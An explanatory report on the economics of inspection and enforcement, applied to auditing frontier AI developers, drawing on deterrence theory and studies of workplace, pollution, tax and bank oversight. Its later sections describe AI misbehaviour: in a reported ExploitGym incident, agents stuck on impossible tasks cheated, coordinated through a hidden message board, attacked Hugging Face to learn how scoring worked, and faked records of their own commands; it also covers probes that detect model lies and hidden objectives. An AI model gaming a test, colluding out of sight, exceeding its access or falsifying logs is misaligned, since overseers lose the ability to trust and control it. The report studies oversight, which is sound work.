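*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) presented this game as a challenge to the economic approach that Becker founded. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same result with two models that were more complicated. Critics replied that Tsebelis had chosen unusual assumptions. According to *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002), Hirshleifer and Rasmusen objected that police can announce a policy and stick to it, and that offenders usually choose how far to break a rule as well as whether to break it. Franckx examined part of the dispute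 by modelling a company that can choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in the fine did not affect how often the company chose the lower of two levels, but large changes could alter which levels it chose between. *Does Punishment Matter* revised the game using mostly British research on crime, and also concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

Tsebelis's result is therefore fragile, but the game still draws attention to the authority's own incentives. If better access to records halved the cost of an inspection to $500,000, the violation rate in the example would fall to 5%, which no increase in the fine achieved. Franckx shows that if an inspection cost more than catching a violator was worth to the authority, the authority would never inspect and the company would spend nothing on compliance, whatever the fine. Letting the authority keep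 the fines would also reduce violations, because catching a violator would then be worth more to it. But Polinsky and Shavell warn that rewarding enforcers for results tempts them to accuse the innocent.

The same mathematics appears in AI training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between one AI model that answers questions and another that audits the answers. In this game's equilibrium, too, the penalty changes how often the auditor checks, while the rate of good behaviour depends on the auditor's own rewards. The paper adds that players who adjust gradually do not generally settle at this equilibrium. If regulators and companies also learn by trial and error, periods of strict and lax enforcement may alternate.

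### Commitment and surprise

The fine regains its effect if the authority can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 21% of the time, whatever it finds. In the example, a violation now costs the developer $500,000 on average, so the developer always complies. The authority inspects hardly more than before, and violations fall from 10% to zero. If being caught cost the developer $100 million, the authority would need to inspect only 11% of the time.

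*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes an inspector who announces the inspection procedure in advance as a leader, because the other side has to respond to a decision already made. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studied inspections that can produce false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure in advance still leads to legal behaviour.

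It is hard for an authority to keep a promise to continue inspecting. Once everyone complies, each inspection finds nothing, and a treasury looking for savings will ask why it is paying for them. A yearly audit required by law resists this pressure better than a power that officials can use at their discretion. But the law only requires the auditor to turn up. An auditor who has found nothing for several years may look less carefully, which would again give developers a reason to break the rules.

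Committing to investigate can also waste money. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares an authority that promises the same level of investigation for every violation with one that first sees how bad a violation is. The promise deters more directly, but it makes the authority investigate small matters too thoroughly. Without the promise, an offender may hold back to avoid attracting attention. Leshem and Tabbach find that the flexible authority does better when sanctions are low enough, because a promise to investigate then deters little.

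Hidden violations need checks that happen without a trigger, even though American fines are low. Leshem and Tabbach's case for flexibility when fines are low concerns violations that the authority can see, such as an oil spill, and investigations that repair part of the damage. The authority can wait and respond to an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, but it cannot respond to a skipped test that it has never heard of.

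The timing of those checks also matters, because a developer that knows inspectors come every March can tighten security in February and relax in April. Bernhard von Stengel, a mathematician at the London School of Economics, studied how an inspector with a limited number of visits should randomise them. Announcing the strategy can make the inspected party comply, but only while some inspections remain. Once a developer has had its only visit of the year, it faces no risk of another until the next year.

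An authority can keep its inspections unpredictable by giving every month the same one in twelve chance of a visit, regardless of past visits. Developers could then never rule out a visit in any month. The average would still be one visit a year, although about 35% of years would pass without any. Surprise visits are most useful for checking conditions that leave little trace, such as who can open the server that holds a model's weights. They are less useful for detecting a skipped test, because a yearly audit can find the gap in the logs months later, provided that nobody has altered them.

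### Harrington's paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American companies seemed to behave better than the deterrence condition predicts. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, most of them complied with environmental rules even though regulators rarely inspected them and seldom punished the violations they found. The expected fines were small compared with the cost of compliance. This became known as Harrington's paradox.

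His own explanation was that authorities watch companies with a bad record closely and mostly leave the others alone. A company that gets caught therefore pays a fine and loses its good standing, which it can earn back only by behaving well for some time.

Suppose a developer caught skipping a test spends the next five years under close supervision, which costs it $20 million a year in staff time and delays. That adds $100 million to L. At a detection probability of 15%, the expected loss is $15 million, enough to deter a violation that would gain the developer $10 million, even without a fine. The authority also saves effort by concentrating on the few companies under supervision.

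Targeting can still leave violations profitable, which matters when the harm is a rare disaster. If the gain were $20 million instead, the developer would do best to violate the rule until the authority caught it, comply for five years and then start again. Compliance most of the time may be good enough for ordinary pollution, but with a dangerous AI model, the harm could come from the one release that nobody tested. Because there are few frontier developers, an authority could probably afford to check all of them each year and use each company's record to decide how deep its check should go.

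Other explanations do not depend on targeting. Authorities may impose small fines on companies that report their own violations and reserve large ones for those that hide them. Polinsky and Shavell show that this need not weaken deterrence. In the example with a $67 million loss and a 15% detection probability, a developer would rather confess and pay slightly less than $10 million than risk being caught. An authority may also overlook a minor breach in return for cooperation on something more important. Some managers obey rules because they think it is right, or because they would be ashamed to be seen breaking them.

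The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. When Norway's environmental authority examined companies in 2001, it found no serious violations, but about 80% of the companies had minor ones. Norwegian penalties were light for minor violations and severe for serious ones, so this pattern is roughly what Becker would have predicted. Inspectors who come rarely and miss many violations will also report high compliance whether or not companies comply.

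For AI rules, it matters which explanation is right. If companies complied because of targeting or lenient treatment of confessions, a new authority could copy those methods. If they complied out of conscience or habit, the American record gives little reason to expect the same of developers racing to release their models, who may gain much more from a violation.

### A published threshold for India's data law

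Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the deterrence condition to India's 2023 data-protection law. In their example, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by neglecting required safeguards. If caught, it pays a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and loses another 1 billion through damage to its reputation. Compliance therefore costs less than violation whenever the yearly probability of being caught exceeds 100 million divided by 3.5 billion, or about 0.029. They conclude that the fines are large enough and that deterrence depends on the authority's ability to detect violations.

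The low threshold of about 3% depends on generous assumptions, including that the authority imposes the maximum legal fine. If it typically imposed a tenth of that and the other losses stayed the same, the threshold would be 8%. If the damage to reputation also shrank to a tenth, the threshold would be 29%. Darapaneni and colleagues describe their figures as illustrative. Nobody has yet measured the law's effect, because its main provisions start to apply only in 2026 and 2027.

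The probability of punishment also depends on the chance that a data breach happens at all. If a careless company suffers a breach once in 20 years, the authority has to catch and punish 57% of breaches to reach the threshold for deterrence. If breaches come once in 50 years, even punishing all of them would not be enough. An AI catastrophe may be far less likely than that in any given year, so a penalty imposed only after one would deter very little. If auditors can report missing safeguards before anything goes wrong, the chance of punishment no longer depends on whether a catastrophe happens.

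Darapaneni and colleagues also estimate that such an auditor, who examines 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and notices 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of catching any particular fault. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to about 69% if the auditor draws a new random sample each time. They recommend sharper or better-targeted checks over more auditors. By their formula, though, perfect checks on the same 8 safeguards would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while examining 16 would raise it to 64%. Their advice therefore depends on cost, because automated checks may be much cheaper than extra staff. The advice would be more persuasive for an auditor who notices only 30% of faults and has far more room to improve.

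## What have inspections achieved in other industries?

Inspections have made workplaces safer, brought in unpaid taxes and reduced theft from public projects, but some have achieved very little. The most useful evidence comes from cases where chance or an arbitrary rule decided whom the inspectors visited. Inspectors normally visit companies that already worry them, so in a simple comparison inspected companies would have more accidents than others, and the inspections would wrongly appear to be the cause.

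### Random safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have inspected but did not. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that there was evidence the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

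The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' logs. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, so logged injuries can rise even when work becomes safer. After OSHA, the federal safety agency, fined a few very large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the reported injury rates at such factories more than doubled. An AI regulator that measured its success by the number of incidents developers report would have the same problem.

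Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Claims at the average firm cost $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $33,000 over five years. He added $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of claims, a range taken from an insurer's survey of executives. Most of the estimated saving depends on that survey. A separate calculation that included lost wages put the benefit to society at very roughly $230,000 per inspection. If costs fell only by the same percentage as the number of injuries, that benefit would be about $83,000.

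The study found no sign that inspections hurt business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. But the estimate for sales was imprecise, ranging from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study could have missed a substantial loss.

The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only moderate, although Levine described the design as a randomised trial, the strongest kind of evidence. The Department gave this rating because the researchers did not have the list from which the inspecting agency drew its random picks and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Still, the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement. The study measured only what happened at inspected firms, so it could not show whether the threat of inspection changed behaviour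 elsewhere.

### Publicity about one company's violations

Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers on the California study, looked for that wider effect in a later paper. In 2009 OSHA standardised its rules on press releases. If an inspection led to fines above a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, the agency sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press. It had not told the public about the threshold. Where the threshold was $40,000, a company fined $39,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $41,000, but only the second got the publicity. Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces near companies just above and just below the threshold, which let him separate the effect of the publicity from that of the inspection.

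In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) found that after a press release about one facility, other facilities complied much better and had fewer injuries. Violations fell by 73% among facilities in the same sector within five kilometres. The effect weakened with distance but was still visible up to 50 kilometres away, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release. This estimate is less certain than the finding it is based on. In a 2017 draft, Johnson conservatively put the number at 40 or more. It also depends on how much an inspection improves compliance at the inspected facility, and the estimates Johnson cites in the draft range from 28% to 48% fewer violations. OSHA can only issue a press release after an inspection has found serious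 violations, so publicity makes inspections more effective but cannot replace them.

Companies seem to have feared the publicity more than the fines. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him so. Starbucks stopped doing business with a maker of flavourings a week after OSHA issued a press release about it. But the effect depended on whether workers could use the information. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that nearby facilities improved a great deal where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. Press releases may also have reminded managers that OSHA existed. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces under their rules.

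### Two experiments on pollution in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these reports left out most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a factory would appear legal without looking suspiciously clean.

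The factories chose and paid their auditors, so auditors known for leniency got more work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably made up their readings without measuring anything.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories and changed the system for about half of them, chosen at random, for two years:

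- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

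Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The number of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the cuts came mostly from factories that had been far above those limits. Those factories had the most to fear,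 since the harshest penalties were kept for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities at least once to about one factory in ten.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some Gujarat factories and assigned the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual inspections, which went to the factories it suspected most. Using a model of the regulator's choices, they estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

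The audit reform worked better because it raised the chance that a check would reveal a serious violation. Extra random inspections only made checks more frequent, mostly at factories whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. If only one factory in ten pollutes enough to risk closure, nine out of ten random visits go to factories that don't face that risk. The audit reform made every factory's report more truthful, including the dirtiest factories' reports, and the regulator was ready to act on them.

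The researchers tested the four changes to the audits as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. More honest reports might have changed nothing under a regulator that never punished anyone.

Random inspections worked in California, perhaps because injuries cost employers money, so an inspector who points out a dangerous machine may be giving the owner useful advice. Advice alone achieves little when a factory dumps waste in a river, because the factory would pay for the treatment while other people got the benefit. American evidence on air pollution also suggests that the cost of compliance matters. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants reduced emissions by 15% on average after an inspection, with larger reductions in industries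 where cutting emissions is cheap. The inspections were not random, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway.

### Audits of tax returns and village roads

Tax authorities can measure how much money an audit brings in. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used internal accounts and audit records from the US tax authority, the IRS. For returns from 2010 to 2014, a dollar spent on audits initially raised $2.17 on average. Data from audits of randomly selected taxpayers showed that the extra tax people paid in later years was at least three times what the audit itself raised. Counting both, an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raised more than $12, and a dollar spent on people with below-median incomes raised $5.

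These ratios do not compare social benefits with social costs, since tax revenue, like a fine, is mainly a transfer. But the study shows that most of an audit's effect on the audited person can come after the audit ends, so an evaluation that counted only the violations found would miss about three-quarters of that effect. Boning and colleagues also found that additional audits brought in about as much revenue as the average audit but cost less. An authority that has already paid for its systems and training can add audits more cheaply.

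Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited 4% of projects. Olken raised this to 100% for some villages and told them in advance. To measure theft, he compared what each village said it had spent with independent engineers' estimates of what the road had cost. Guaranteed audits reduced the missing share of spending by eight percentage points, which Olken judged more than enough to pay for them, but they did not eliminate theft.

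In other villages, Olken encouraged residents to monitor the project themselves. This reduced theft from wages but not from spending on materials, which made up three-quarters of the cost. A likely reason is that labourers notice when their own pay is missing, whereas the whole village shares the loss when a road has too little gravel.

### Access to the files of banks and auditors

The closest evidence on record access comes from bank supervision. In 1983 the body that supervised savings banks in several southern US states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners left rather than move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that, with fewer examinations, savings banks in the district grew faster and made riskier loans, and more of them failed. The district included Texas, where oil and property prices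 later collapsed, so the study had to separate the effect of weak supervision from that of a regional slump.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each US Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size in districts that have bigger ones. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district. Those banks held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, and their growth and profits were no lower. The extra supervision apparently reduced risk without a large cost to the banks, although supervisors' time was not randomly assigned.

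The United States also inspects the auditors of public companies. After a series of accounting scandals, a 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit these companies, reads auditors' working papers, and can investigate and fine auditors. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, even though companies in those countries sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These results measure audit quality only indirectly, since nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. The possibility of inspection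 seems to have affected auditors' work even before any particular visit.

### Evasion and fraud

Even accurate measurements can be misleading when companies know the inspection timetable. Many American air-quality monitors used to take a sample only once every six days, on dates published in advance. Using satellite data, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found that the air was significantly dirtier on the other days, especially in places at risk of breaking federal limits. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials took part in the evasion.

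Deliberate fraud is even harder to detect, because the company prepares false evidence for the auditor. Enron, an American energy company, used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. Andersen knew about many of these arrangements, and in 2000 Enron paid it more for other services than for auditing. More access would not have removed Andersen's strong reasons to accept what it saw.

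EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, failed to check evidence at its source. It had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade when the company admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. The financial regulator also failed, responding to journalists' 2019 reports of suspicious accounts by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint that named some of the journalists.

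These two cases show that a large, reputable firm can audit a company for years without stopping a fraud that affects most of its business. But we cannot estimate from them how often audits miss fraud, because frauds that auditors catch early rarely become famous.

### What carries over to AI

The California study needed more than 800 firms to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, too few for any experiment to detect an effect of that size, so evidence from other industries will remain important for a long time.

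The weak effect of random inspections in Gujarat should not apply directly to frontier AI developers, because an authority can check all of them each year instead of choosing which to visit. But the same problem may arise when inspectors choose which records to read within a company. An inspector who opens log files at random will probably find less than one who follows up a tip or a gap in the records. Officials new to the field may not yet know where to look, so they would give up less by picking some files at random.

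Publicity about one AI developer's violations would probably affect other developers less than OSHA's press releases affected neighbouring companies. Many of those American companies had hardly thought about OSHA before the press release, while AI developers follow one another closely and already attract constant press coverage. Publicity could still work if business customers or engineers who are hard to replace threatened to leave. But they would need to know what the violation was, and a heavily redacted audit report might leave that out.

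The conflict of interest in Gujarat should also arise in AI audits, and could be worse. An AI auditor might have only a few possible clients, so losing one would hurt it more than it would hurt an auditor with hundreds. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses its auditor and could pick a more lenient one the next year. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit systems and found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves in dangerous industries dominated by a few firms, such as nuclear power. They did not measure whether public auditing works better.

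**Rare and large harms.** The 9.4% fall in injuries and the $12 return on tax audits don't show how much an AI inspection would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose inspections cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The average wait between disasters would lengthen from 100 years to 111, and nobody could observe the difference in time to learn from it. Inspections should still make AI companies follow rules more closely, as they have in other industries, but this will prevent disasters only if the rules require the right precautions.

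Because disasters are rare, the California result is also less likely to hold for expensive precautions. Employers there saw injuries regularly and saved money by preventing them. A developer that delays a release to repeat a weapons test pays for the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people, as it did when factories in Gujarat reduced river pollution. Inspections without penalties may therefore persuade developers to fix a careless mistake in a server's settings but not to postpone a launch.

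Olken's result on village monitoring should also hold for AI. Users will complain when a chatbot gives bad answers, but they won't notice if the company skipped a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

**Vague standards.** The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney against the same numerical limit. Some AI rules allow equally definite checks, such as which version of a model the company tested or who had access to the server that held its weights. The results of the Gujarat reform and Olken's finding about audits that are certain to happen should both apply to these rules. It is much harder to measure whether a test was demanding enough or whether a safety committee took its job seriously. Two competent auditors could disagree on these questions, and an accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for agreeing with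 the person who checked their work.

Bank supervision is a better guide when inspectors must judge whether a company manages its risks well, because bank examiners make the same judgment. Closer supervision has been found to reduce risk in banking, and it should do the same in AI if officials understand the technology and can order changes. A new authority would find it hard to meet both conditions. Bank examiners also have the advantage of long experience with how banks fail.

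The finding on inspections of auditors should hold for AI as well, once there are standards for judging auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, but they say the standards for how companies work with outside assessors are still at an early stage. Inspecting auditors before there is agreement on what a good audit is could encourage paperwork more than careful investigation.

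An audit's findings about a particular AI model probably won't last as long as the five-year improvement in California. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Habits may last longer. A developer that starts keeping complete test logs for an auditor will probably continue, much as audited taxpayers kept paying more. But the later benefits may not be three times the immediate ones, as they were for tax audits, because AI safety tests change more from year to year than tax returns do.

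Zou's finding should apply at least as strongly to AI, because a developer can change its security settings faster than a power station can reduce its emissions. Continuous logs that staff cannot alter would help more than frequent inspections on known dates.

Enron and Wirecard show the risk of relying on documents that the audited company selects. An auditor who wants to know how much computing power an AI developer used for a training run could ask the cloud provider, just as EY could have asked the bank in Singapore. If the developer owns its data centres, there may be no outside party to ask.

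## How much can an auditor of an AI developer find?

A law can ensure that an auditor visits a developer every year, but not that the auditor notices anything. Of the three chances that make up the detection probability, the weakest is probably the chance that a check finds an existing violation. That chance depends on what the auditor can see and on whether the company made an honest mistake or is hiding something.

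### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading AI audits by four assurance levels. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; company documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Most of what the company states about its own practices |
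| 2, moderate: months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Carelessness, broken promises and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high: several years | The internal workings of all models; all relevant decisions and safety messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
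| 4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a completely new method of evasion |

A level 1 auditor would probably miss the skipped weapons test. They would ask whether the company had tested the final version of the model, staff would say yes, and the auditor would have little way to check.

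At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads the records of its release decisions. They also compare statistical patterns in the model's answers to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company uses. This comparison matters when a company has tested one version and released another. An auditor whose sample included the weapons test would probably discover the problem, unless someone had forged the log.

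Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest anyone had reached by then, and expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for the computing power a company uses, which is technically hard. Level 4 also requires proof that nobody has tampered with the chips. Other obstacles are organisational, since someone other than the developer has to pay for a level 3 audit and an oversight body has to read the unredacted report.

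The levels are based on expert judgement. They indicate which kinds of violation an auditor should be able to find, but not how often the auditor would find them.

### What access, data and computing power contribute

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many of the model's answers it received and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Deeper access added the model's confidence in that answer, and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer. The researchers ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

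One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Deeper access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and collecting more answers reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This is as expected, because a fairness gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them needs little else to estimate it.

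Access mattered much more when the developer falsified answers. In this task, a dishonest developer passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The substitute reversed the model's prediction but looked about equally confident. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many answers it received.

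The model's confidence raised the average score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together these brought the average to only about 0.69, although that includes probes with very little data. Performance improved little beyond about 100 questions per model.

The imaginary developer in this task also put fairly little effort into its deception. It falsified the question but handed over the genuine internal numbers that the substitute question had produced. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing those numbers to be harder than changing an answer. But an auditor would need a more capable probe and many samples to detect invented numbers.

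The remaining task was to tell whether a language model was lying. The team used four publicly available models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The team counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the average score by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

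With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on average. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as a model pretending not to know something dangerous, the average fell to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the old ones.

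A probe's score can be roughly converted into the share of lies it would catch, which is what an enforcer needs to know. Suppose the probe's suspicion ratings for honest and dishonest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor tolerates false alarms on 5% of honest replies. A probe with a score of 0.99 would then catch about 95% of lies, and one with a score of 0.67 would catch about 15%. Auditors seldom know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

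### Can more data replace access?

Developers resist deep access more than extra questions, but auditors can accept extra questions instead only for some violations. An audit for fairness gaps would lose very little if the developer kept the model's hidden layers secret and let the auditor ask more questions. But when the violation was falsified answers, no number of questions made up for seeing only the final answers.

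Lie detection fell in between. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90, and one with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data helped almost as much as one hidden layer. A probe with both 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.98.

How much an auditor can detect with a given level of access also varies between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. A regulator that based its access requirements on tests of one model could set them too low for another.

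The study did not test access to documents or logs, although Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend their method to both. Such records are the most important evidence of many violations. For example, an auditor cannot use a probe to find out that a company skipped a test, though a probe may help them detect that a model is lying.

Real audits could do worse than these results suggest, because the researchers gave their probes many examples already labelled as honest or false, which an auditor would rarely have. But a better method might achieve more than these probes with the same resources.

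*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open-ended test, an auditing game in which teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model questions did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell which of them it needed. There were also far too few teams to estimate a detection rate. Players in such a game also have a reason to keep searching, which an auditor may lack when a company appears to have no problems.

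### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked.

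Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked this out from the agents' messages and transcripts. Before their review, people believed that only one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Outsiders with access to records can therefore substantially change the public's understanding of an incident, even in a short time.

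The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact their report. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. An enforcer would want to know both, since they bear on whether the company followed its own safety framework. The Decoder reported that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, believes a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and searching the training data.

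The investigators' first batch of evidence was much too small. The original plan was a two-day visit, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler and broader search. If the terms had allowed only two days, the report would have been based on the smaller selection.

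To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Other auditors could do the same wherever two systems record the same events separately, using one record to find what is missing from the other. A company that wanted to hide something would then have to alter both records.

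The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the agents that had used the message board also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that their own agents had misled them.

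The logs were not entirely reliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an auditor of an AI developer may find false records even when the company is honest.

The investigation shows what outsiders can learn about an incident that a company already knows about and has invited them to study. It is much weaker evidence of how likely they are to discover an incident that nobody has told them about. The investigators also admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector who does not need an invitation would feel less of that pressure.

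### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has found statements by a developer that did not match the developer's internal evidence. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

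From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, and test results for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

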